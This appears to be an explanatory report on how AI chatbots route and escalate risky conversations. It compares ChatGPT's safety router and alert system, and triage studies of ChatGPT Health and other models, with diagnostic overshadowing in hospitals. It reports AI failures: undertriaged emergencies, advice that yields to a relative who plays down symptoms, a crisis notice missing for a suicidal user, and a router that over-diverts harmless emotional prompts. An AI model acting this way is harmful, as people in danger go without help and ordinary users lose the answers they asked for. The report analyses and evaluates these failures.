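About half of the psychiatric patients were at level 3, in line with the guidelines, but level 3 is too low for a heart attack. A nurse who mistook a heart attack for a psychiatric problem could follow the psychiatric guidelines, give the patient priority over many others in the waiting room, and still undertriage them. If nobody ever found the heart attack, that patient would count in the 2012 data as a psychiatric case with an appropriate level.

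American figures show the same pattern across all kinds of visit. *Analysis of emergency department visits for all reasons by adults with depression* used survey data from 2014 to 2016 and reported that 17.8% of patients with depression received one of the two most urgent triage levels, compared with 11.9% of other patients. Hospitals also admitted a larger share of them (21.1% against 12%), so they may have been sicker. An AI service could likewise escalate conversations about depression more often than average and still miss the physical emergencies in them.

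### Later studies of missed illness

*Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* (Liberati, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider evidence. Of 37 studies with a sound comparison group, 29 found significantly more undiagnosed or late-diagnosed physical illness in people with mental health conditions. Some of that could be because patients put off seeking care. Fifteen studies looked only at what happened after patients sought care, and 14 of these found a higher risk of diagnostic error. That count is slightly high, because it includes an experiment whose main difference could have been due to chance. The review did not combine the results into an average effect.

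One of the reviewed studies covers a group that the Ontario researchers left out, people who were sent home from an emergency department and admitted with a heart attack soon afterwards. Among 44,473 heart attack admissions in an American health system, 574 followed an emergency visit in the previous 30 days that had ended with a diagnosis of nonspecific chest pain or breathlessness. The adjusted odds of a missed heart attack were 1.48 times as high for patients with a mental health condition, and 1.90 times as high for those who also misused drugs or alcohol. Misses were still rare, at a rate of 1.9% for patients with anxiety and 1.2% for those without it.

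The review also includes two small randomised experiments, which can test cause and effect more directly. In one, 60 nurses read about a man with a possible heart attack and estimated the probability that he was having one. Each nurse read a randomly assigned version that mentioned medication for schizophrenia, medication for anxiety or neither. The average estimate was 35.0% with schizophrenia medication, 49.5% with anxiety medication and 50.6% with neither.

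This result fits poorly with the idea that staff simply choose a plausible alternative explanation for the symptoms. Anxiety is a common cause of chest pain and schizophrenia is not, yet only the schizophrenia medication lowered the estimate. Perhaps the nurses gave less weight to the man's account of his symptoms once they thought he had a psychotic illness. The experiment had only about 20 nurses in each group, too few to settle the question.

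In the other experiment, 59 physicians tried to diagnose a complicated case of pernicious anaemia, a blood disorder. They got it right 40.7% of the time when the patient also had depression and 59.4% when the patient did not, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.15). The gap appeared among physicians who ordered few tests, but there was no clear difference among those who ordered many. Ordering tests regardless of a depression diagnosis may offer some protection, but the physicians chose how many to order, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway.

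### The department's part in the error

The woman from the methadone clinic had a distracted team, and her laboratory report was slow. Raven suggests automatic alerts for critical results, so that busy staff don't have to keep checking for them. In Ontario, heart attack patients' triage levels depended more on which hospital they went to than on any characteristic of the patients themselves. The share of heart attack patients triaged at level 1 or 2 rose from 49.7% in 2000–2001 to 66.7% in 2004–2005, so hospitals can improve quickly.

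Liberati, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed patients, carers and staff at three English hospitals for *An ethnographic study of diagnosis of physical illness in people with mental health conditions*. They found that staff sometimes took physical symptoms less seriously when a patient had a mental health condition, but they argue that blaming individual judgement misses much of the problem. Emergency departments are designed for clear, urgent physical problems and handle a mixture of physical and psychiatric symptoms less well.

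Patients and clinicians knew about the risk and tried to work around it. Some played down the psychiatric history, some stressed the most alarming physical symptoms, and some were extra cautious. As a result, some patients' physical symptoms got too little attention and others' were investigated too much. Similarly, if mentioning suicidal thoughts to an AI service brings up a crisis notice when users want help with chest pain, some will probably stop mentioning those thoughts.

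Part of the trouble is deciding which team is responsible for the patient. *Closing the gaps*, based on 284 hours of observation and 20 staff interviews at three English emergency departments, describes split responsibility between physical and mental health teams and difficulty arranging joint assessments. The 25 emergency clinicians interviewed for *Emergency department staff views and experiences on diagnostic overshadowing* (van Nieuwenhuizen, Henderson and colleagues, 2013) also described trouble working with mental health services under a four-hour target for discharging patients. Some avoided psychiatric patients because they feared violence.

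Andreu, Giménez-Palomo and colleagues (2024) report in *Triage mistakes in the Psychiatry Emergency Room* that staff in Spain and some other European countries usually classify patients as "organic" or "psychiatric" on arrival, which is a form of single-label routing. The paper describes three patients whom triage staff at a Barcelona hospital sent straight to the psychiatric emergency room in July 2023, even though they needed medical treatment or a medical check first. Three cases don't show how often this happens.

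### What a router designer can infer

A correct label may draw attention away from a second danger. If a router has labelled a conversation "self-harm", a later model or human reviewer given that label may classify a tight chest as panic. One precaution is to assess medical danger separately, using the whole conversation but not the label. Hiding the user's mention of depression would be a mistake, because it is evidence about the other risk.

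Designers can also test for the effect directly by writing pairs of messages that describe identical physical symptoms, adding a history of depression to one message in each pair, and counting how often the medical safeguard changes. This repeats the nurses' experiment with software, which makes it practical to run thousands of times.

The Ontario study can't replace such a test. It was observational, so patients with depression may have described their symptoms differently, and adjusting for age or vital signs would not remove that difference. The difference matters a great deal for a router, which has only the user's words. Triage nurses also may not always have known about the depression, because a doctor could have added it to the chart later. The study did not cover software or the opposite error, in which an obvious medical problem leads staff to overlook suicidal thoughts.

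## ChatGPT's safety router

ChatGPT had a router before OpenAI used one for safety. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using software to choose between two models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before replying, took the hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI kept training the router on several signals, including how often users switched models themselves and which answers they preferred. These signals are sensible for judging how hard a question is, but they are probably poor for detecting danger, since someone in a crisis may well prefer the less careful answer.

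On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon use ChatGPT's router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick in its tests.

Testing started later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. The router decides message by message, so a user can get one answer from the substitute model and the next from their usual one. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. Turley said the router switches models for "sensitive and emotional topics", which is a much broader category than acute distress. Most people who write about an emotional topic such as a grandparent's funeral are not in danger.

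A router that decides message by message can still take earlier messages into account. OpenAI's September announcement describes the router's choice as based on "the conversation context" but doesn't specify how far back that context goes. This matters a lot for co-occurring risks, because a user may mention suicidal thoughts in one message and a tight chest ten messages later.

### From a reasoning model to the default model

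OpenAI soon changed where the router sent these conversations. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, on 3 October 2025 and found that the new version handled them as well as the reasoning model did. From then on, if the user had selected the automatic setting or any non-reasoning model, the router sent the sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, which replied sooner.

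Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model. Storyboard18 concluded that these users had lost the safeguard for sensitive conversations, and gave OpenAI's position that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, had improved enough to handle them. The loss may have been smaller than this suggests, because the October rule already sent most of these conversations to an Instant model, which these users now get by default.

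In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, along with the original GPT-5 models. Its model release notes through August 2026 make no further mention of where ChatGPT sends distressed users' messages. When OpenAI described its handling of sensitive conversations in May 2026, it didn't mention a router, but described training the default model, by then GPT-5.5 Instant, to detect warning signs itself.

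It is therefore unclear whether the safety router of September 2025 still runs. Some automatic routing remained in March 2026, at least for business customers. The evidence is thin, but OpenAI has probably moved much of the router's job into the default model, since the system card had already announced a plan to merge the router's functions into a single model.

The May update also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations that raised a serious concern. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

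A safety summary could lead the model to explain a new symptom wrongly, just as a note of depression on a hospital chart can mislead a clinician. OpenAI checked that the summaries did not make everyday answers noticeably worse, but it has not reported whether a summary about self-harm makes the model more likely to attribute chest pain to panic.

### Users moved off their chosen model

Many of the users who objected in September 2025 had chosen GPT-4o, but another model answered some of their messages. According to The Decoder, they found this patronising and criticised OpenAI for not telling them when or why it happened. Some also felt the company was mixing up child protection with restrictions on everyone.

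Lex (2025), a user who tested the system on 28 September, concluded in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that it was diverting prompts to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". According to The Decoder's summary of the analysis, harmless emotional or personal prompts often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Users also identified what looked like a separate model for possibly illegal requests. These findings are reconstructions from outside OpenAI, whose public statements confirm neither the model names nor these triggers. Because one user chose the test prompts, the results also can't show how often the router diverts ordinary conversations.

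If the reports are right, the router was over-escalating. The harm in each case is small, perhaps a stiffer answer from a model the user didn't ask for. But users may learn to leave their feelings out, like the hospital patients who played down their psychiatric history.

Turley replied that OpenAI already routed difficult questions in a similar way, and that the aim was always to give answers in line with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. He said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but this helps only users who already suspect a switch. He didn't address the harmless prompts.

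A month later, OpenAI published better evidence for its position in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Clinicians compared the models' answers in difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the kind of risk. That is a decent argument for moving someone in crisis off GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether the router should have moved someone who was merely sad.

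### How many users show signs of danger

The same post gives OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the third can be converted the same way.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
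|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls all of these figures initial estimates and warns that they may change materially.

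OpenAI notes in a footnote that some users and messages show more than one type of risk, such as self-harm and emotional reliance, but does not report how many. The three shares add up to 0.37% of users, so if everyone affected showed exactly two of the signs, they would make up 0.185% of users, or about 1.5 million people a week. The overlap could also be tiny. Its size is the most useful number OpenAI could add for anyone deciding whether one label per conversation is enough. Medical emergencies are not among the categories, so the estimates don't show how many users have both suicidal thoughts and chest pain.

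Signs of suicidal thoughts appear in only about 1 message in 2,000, so most flags are likely to be false alarms. If a router had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity (both invented figures), only about one in 23 flags would be correct. OpenAI accepts in another footnote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. The users' complaints are consistent with frequent false alarms.

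### What else a flagged conversation can trigger

A different model is only one of the safeguards in ChatGPT. The others differ in their triggers and in who hears about the problem.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | Signs of distress or self-harm | The user |
| Parental alert | Serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or an account deactivated over violence | A parent or guardian with a linked account |
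| Trusted-contact alert | Serious self-harm concern | One adult the user has named |
| Ended chat, then a possible account pause | Fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | The user |
| Ban | Breaking the rules on violence | The user |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk to others | Law enforcement |

ChatGPT can offer crisis resources without a human decision. It shows local helplines, encourages the user to contact professionals or people close to them, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

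Parental alerts began in September 2025 and at first covered only self-harm. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now lists two more triggers, eating-disorder concerns and account deactivations. Specially trained reviewers check self-harm and eating-disorder concerns before an alert goes out, but the review of account deactivations "may differ". The parent gets a brief description of the type of concern but no transcript. The teenager can end the alerts at any time by unlinking the accounts, but the parent is notified.

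In May 2026, OpenAI launched a scheme that lets adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the contact must accept within a week. When automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. An hour is quick for getting a friend to call but far too slow for an overdose, and OpenAI does not present the alert as a substitute for emergency services.

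Conversations about violence follow a separate route. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not specified a target, method and time. On 30 October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI may pause an account after ChatGPT ends several chats this way.

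### Alerts that did not arrive

The parental alerts did poorly in outside tests. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about cutting herself for 15 minutes. On another account, a tester wrote about making a plan to "end it" and continued for half an hour, and some conversations lasted an hour.

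The accounts were new, which may explain some of this. OpenAI's help page warns that alerts may take up to a few hours to start working after a family links its accounts. The software may also have flagged the conversations, but human reviewers decided against an alert or hadn't reached them yet. The testers could not see which step had failed. The cause makes no difference to the family, because a parent who has just switched the feature on will reasonably assume that it works.

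These silences seem inconsistent with OpenAI's stated preference. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that the company expected occasional false alarms and preferred to alert parents anyway, which implies a low threshold for escalation, at least in its stated policy.

### When a wrong label does harm

In autumn 2025, the router sent messages showing several kinds of risk to the same model, GPT-5 Instant. If the router mislabeled panic as suicidal thoughts, the message still reached that model, which could respond to what the user had written. A wrong label therefore did little harm as long as the router escalated the message.

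Such a system can be more likely to escalate a message that contains two risks, because either one is enough to trigger the switch. If a router caught each risk 80% of the time, independently of the other, it would escalate 96% of the messages that contained both. Real signals are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

The model that receives the routed conversations has to handle all of them well. On a set of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading found that the October version of GPT-5 gave the intended kind of response 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. Even a perfectly accurate router would have been of limited use if it sent those conversations to the August model. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

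With alerts and referrals, the kind of risk decides who finds out. An adult whose conversation suggests an eating disorder triggers no alert to a trusted contact, while the same conversation on a linked teenager's account may reach a parent. Someone who writes about killing themselves and their partner needs both the self-harm and the violence routes, and a self-harm label alone would at most get a friend to check in, with no warning about the partner. (The two routes can also conflict, for example if a police visit makes a suicidal person less safe.)

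A system can also identify the right kind of risk but apply too weak a safeguard, if the safeguards for that risk differ in strength. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community of Tumbler Ridge in Canada after an attack there. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police to an account it banned the previous June. OpenAI had found the account, but the ban only removed the user from ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company learned of the danger. In triage terms, this was closer to a nurse assigning a heart attack patient to level 3 than to a nurse never seeing the patient.

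Escalating too far also causes harm here, and much more than an unwanted change of model does. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He may have been a danger to the child. His lawyer denies guilt and argues that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

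A service with safeguards this different needs a separate threshold for each. A probability of danger high enough to justify showing a helpline number can be too low to justify calling the police, so one yes-or-no decision per conversation can't be right for both.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published the escalation thresholds for any of these safeguards, the router's sensitivity and specificity, the share of messages it diverts, or the number of alerts sent to parents and trusted contacts. It has also not explained whether the router produces a label, a score or both, or how it combines several signals in one conversation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether two weak signs of different kinds would add up to an escalation, or whether each would fall short of its own threshold and trigger nothing.

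The only recent count is more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that it was published without a comparison to earlier quarters, a breakdown by country or type of threat, or the number of arrests. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but the count is consistent with good detection, excessive caution or missing most real cases.

OpenAI may disclose more in early 2027, when it plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work but has not said which measures it will report. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing figures on referrals by country, bans or chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

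## ChatGPT Health: a crisis notice that disappeared

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and ask about their own test results, on 7 January 2026. Less than two months later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of it in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). One finding was that a suicidal patient got a crisis notice when he described his symptoms, but not when his message also contained normal laboratory results.

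Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health and says about 40 million people use the tool daily. That figure seems to count everyone who asks ChatGPT health questions. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT such questions, while only a limited number had access to ChatGPT Health. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, when a chatbot may be a person's only source of advice before deciding whether to go to hospital.

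### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 60 cases in 21 medical specialties. These were really 30 patients in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was, on a scale of four levels:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
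- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The researchers then varied four details of each case: the patient's race, their gender, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Each detail had two options, so each of the 60 cases had 16 versions, for a total of 960 conversations.

Each conversation was a single message, laid out more like an exam question than a chat. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information provided, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one letter and give a confidence percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

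### Errors at both ends of the scale

ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of the emergencies, telling those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also overtriaged nearly 65% of the non-urgent cases, recommending a doctor's visit when home care would have been enough, and triaged the rest correctly. It was most accurate on cases of intermediate urgency.

These rates can't be compared directly with those for nurses in the Kaiser hospitals, because the Mount Sinai physicians judged written cases against guidelines, while the nurses' rates were based on what happened next in real visits. The researchers also chose the mix of cases, and a later replication showed that this choice greatly affected the 52% figure.

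The advice was also sensitive to other people's opinions. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Fox News that ChatGPT Health became "nearly 12 times more likely" to downplay symptoms when a family member in the case called them nothing serious. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 11.7, which is not the same as a ratio of probabilities. If an outcome had a 5% chance to begin with, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise it to about 38%, or a little under eight times as likely. The effect is still large, and it is worrying because relatives often say such things.

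### The patient with normal laboratory results

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner for the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline when a user describes thoughts of self-harm. Researchers tested this with the case of a 27-year-old patient who said he had been thinking about taking a lot of pills. When he described only his symptoms, the banner appeared every time. When the researchers added normal laboratory results and changed nothing else, it appeared in none of 16 attempts.

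A split this clear can't plausibly be due to chance. But the 16 attempts all used versions of one patient's message, with details such as race and gender changed, so they are good evidence about this message but much weaker evidence about suicidal users in general.

The result resembles diagnostic overshadowing because information about one part of a patient's health seems to hide a danger in another. The Ontario heart attack study could only examine whether a psychiatric history hid a physical emergency. Here, ChatGPT Health failed to respond to a psychiatric emergency when physical information was present.

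The resemblance is limited. A doctor may wrongly attribute a patient's tight chest to depression, but normal blood tests don't even seem to explain why a man is thinking about taking pills, and they don't indicate whether he will. Perhaps the closest human equivalent is a doctor who reads a page of normal results, feels reassured about the patient in general and moves on.

Software could also lose the notice in ways that have nothing to do with reassurance. Three seem plausible:

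- **Dilution.** If the software scores a whole message for signs of self-harm, a table of laboratory values makes the sentence about pills a smaller part of the text. The score could then fall below the escalation threshold.
- **Sorting by topic.** If the software first decides what a message is about, it might file this one under "test results" and never check it for self-harm. This would be single-label routing in its plainest form.
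- **Dependence on the reply.** If the software also reads the model's answer, a reply that spends its 150 words on blood tests might give it less reason to show a crisis line.

The study's result is consistent with all three explanations, and also with something like overshadowing. Outsiders can't look up OpenAI's thresholds, but they could settle much of the question by experiment. Replacing the laboratory results with an equally long passage about a holiday would test for dilution. Replacing the normal results with abnormal ones would help show whether reassurance matters. If the crisis notice disappeared because the normal results were reassuring, abnormal results should bring it back.

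The right fix depends on the cause. If the cause is dilution, the system should score each message in smaller pieces. If it is sorting by topic, the self-harm check has to run on every message. Neither change would help much if the model treats normal blood tests as evidence that a suicidal person is safe.

This patient also had only one danger, his suicidal thoughts, because his laboratory results were normal. The case therefore doesn't test co-occurring risks, and we can't use it to predict how the software would respond to a user with both suicidal thoughts and real chest pain. The chest pain might cause the software to miss the suicidal thoughts in the same way, or it might make the software more cautious about the whole message.

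### Were the notices backwards?

In Mount Sinai's announcement, Nadkarni describes the notices as "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a person said how they intended to hurt themselves. Describing a method generally signals more immediate danger.

The patient with the pills doesn't fit this description very well. He named a method, and he got the notice every time when his case included no laboratory results. A system that was truly backwards should have withheld the notice in both versions. The safer reading is that the notice was erratic, and that in some comparisons the person in less danger happened to get it. This is still a problem, because a user who sees no crisis notice may think their situation isn't so serious, when on this evidence its absence meant very little.

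OpenAI welcomed research on AI in health care but objected to the study's method. Its spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The company said it was still improving safety before a wider release. Gizmodo similarly reports OpenAI's view that people should think of ChatGPT as a work in progress.

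The objection is fair for triage levels, because a nurse who could not ask an asthma patient any questions would also do worse. It is much less convincing for the crisis notice. A person who writes that he has been thinking about taking a lot of pills has already given enough information to justify showing a phone number, and he may not send a second message.

### Four cases behind the headline

The most detailed criticism came from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney, in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They examined the data that the Mount Sinai team had released and found that the 52% came from four of the 60 cases, the only ones whose single correct answer was the emergency department. The four cases cover a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood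 dangerously acidic, each with and without objective data. Each case had 16 variants, and 33 of the 64 responses (52%) recommended care that was not urgent enough.

ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32 (16%). The overall figure of 52% averages these two very different rates, and including a third illness could have raised or lowered it considerably. Ramaswamy says ChatGPT Health did well in textbook emergencies such as stroke, which are not among the four cases. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

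Even the asthma patient's case is disputed. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send that patient to the emergency room. The physician who checked the Macquarie team's work, a co-author of the paper, did not think the emergency room was the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

### Letters and sentences

The Macquarie team suspected that the exam format was producing some of the errors. In a first study, they wrote their own asthma case and asked each of five models about it 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level 4 times out of 25 when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's emergency recommendations rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care all 25 times in both formats.

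An earlier version of the paper concluded from the first study that format drove the failures. The team then ran a stricter test on the original 60 cases with six models, which partly reversed that result. This test presented the plain version of each case in several formats without changing the medical facts. Two AI models acted as judges and converted the free-text answers into triage levels. The table shows how often the six models, with two runs each, sent the four emergency patients to the emergency department. Where the judges disagreed, it gives both counts.

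| | Original exam format | Everyday language, free-text answer | Everyday language, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with data | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with data | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Undertriage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

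This time free text gave the worst result. In another condition, the team kept the original wording and removed only the instructions about how to answer, and undertriage on these cases was 35%. Accuracy across all 60 cases varied little, from 79% to 84%.

The free-text errors look less alarming given the advice itself. The models typically told the diabetic patient without test results that this looked like ketoacidosis, that he should check his glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded this as level C, which means care within 24 to 48 hours. The scale has no level for "today", so this sensible advice was scored as less urgent than it was. Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage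 was at level C.

About 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. In an ordinary chat the patient would reply and the advice could change, but the test scored the first answer as final. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue persuasively that the most important missing experiment is one that gives the models scripted answers to their questions.

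They also caution that each format produced new answers, so a difference between two columns could come from different advice, different scoring of the same advice, or both.

### What survives the criticism

The replication does not show that the exam format alone caused ChatGPT Health's errors. The Mount Sinai team had also asked for a letter answer, and in that format the six other models undertriaged only 17% of the time, always on the asthma case without data. If the format alone were the cause, those models should have undertriaged more often.

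Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that 17% should be compared with ChatGPT Health's results on the plain versions alone, where it undertriaged one case of four, or 25%. That figure probably understates the problem, because ChatGPT Health undertriaged 15 of 16 variants of the asthma case without data, and the plain version was the one exception. It also undertriaged 13 of 16 variants of the asthma case with data, including the plain one, while the other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. In its explanation for one asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health had identified early signs of respiratory failure.

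The plain versions also leave out the relative who says it is nothing serious. The Macquarie team did run all 16 variants of the two symptom-only cases on two models, and the results suggest that this omission matters. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency department for the diabetic patient in 8 of 8 variants when nobody played down the symptoms, and in 1 of 8 when somebody did. GPT-5.2 got all 16 right. So the effect that Ramaswamy and colleagues reported also occurs in at least one model besides ChatGPT Health, but not in every model.

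None of this applies to the crisis notice. The Macquarie team could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so they sent messages directly to several companies' underlying models, which bypasses whatever OpenAI's app adds. They measured which triage level the models chose, not whether a notice appeared, even for the few psychiatric patients among their 60 cases.

Their argument about format doesn't explain the missing notice either. For the patient with the pills, ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter both in the version where the notice appeared and in the one where it didn't. Format could still matter, because a message laid out as an exam question may look less like it comes from a person in trouble. In an ordinary chat, the notice might still appear when the laboratory results are included, but nobody can tell from these 32 conversations.

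### Newer models

The Mount Sinai results all date from early 2026, and OpenAI has replaced its default models since then. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health had done worst. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases (8%). This is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 88% on one asthma patient, because the study tested the general chatbot with different questions.

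Newer evidence on suicidal users comes from the research organisation Transluce, which in August 2026 published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes responded poorly when it was less clear, for example in creative writing or roleplay about suicide. A message that consists mostly of blood test results could be another unclear case.

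*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. If the same is true of ChatGPT Health, the model may have recognised that the patient with the pills was in danger and still failed to show the notice. An evaluation that only measures whether a model recognises risk would miss this failure.

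Anyone with access to the current version could repeat the original comparison in an afternoon. The test would need more than one suicidal patient and three messages for each: one with normal results, one with abnormal results, and one with irrelevant text of the same length. The crisis notice should appear for every message. Some added text can justify removing a self-harm label, such as an explanation that the sentence is a line from a play, but a normal blood count does not.

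## Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health included few psychiatric patients, and its 52% undertriage figure came from two physical illnesses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots from eight companies on 112 psychiatric cases, 28 of them emergencies, for 1,680 trials in all. The triage scale was nearly the same as in the Mount Sinai test: A for self-care or an existing appointment, B for assessment within a week, C for assessment within 24 to 48 hours and D for emergency care now.

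### A grid of presentations and dangers

Two psychiatrists planned the cases on a grid of nine presentations and nine risks. The presentations are suicidality, depression, anxiety, emotional crisis, mood disorder with psychosis, other psychosis, eating disorders, substance use, and confusion with a physical cause such as dementia. The risks are suicide, psychiatric deterioration, violence, accidental injury, physical decline, financial or reputational harm, harm to dependants, inability to protect oneself, and self-neglect. Of the 81 combinations, they used 28 that could plausibly occur at any level of urgency, with one case per level for each.

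The grid separates what a person presents with from what endangers them. Depression, for example, appears with four risks, including suicide and harm to dependants. A depressed parent who has no thoughts of suicide may still have stopped feeding their children. If a test recorded only the presentation, a chatbot could do well on depression by looking for suicidal thoughts, and nobody would notice that it missed the risk to the children.

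The grid still gives each case only one main risk. Other dangers could appear in the background, but the researchers scored only the level of urgency. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the chatbot detected every danger in the message.

GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and reviewed them in a separate step. One of the psychiatrists then checked all 112 and rejected none. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a message from the patient or, about a quarter of the time, from someone else, such as a relative. Each message had to contain every fact needed to choose the level, and the median length was 564 words. Few people in a crisis write such a complete account, so chatbots may well miss more emergencies in ordinary use.

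### Errors toward too much urgency

| Correct level | Chose the correct level | Chose a more urgent level | Chose a less urgent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 46.2% | 53.8% | not possible |
| B (intermediate) | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| C (urgent) | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| D (emergency) | 94.5% | not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), choosing level C every time. Five emergency trials are missing because two Grok models went offline before the researchers could repeat them. The 95% interval for the undertriage rate is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the trials reuse the same 28 emergencies and 15 chatbots, and the misses are concentrated in a few emergencies and a few chatbots. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick account for 14 of the 23 misses. The other 13 chatbots missed 2.5% of their emergencies.

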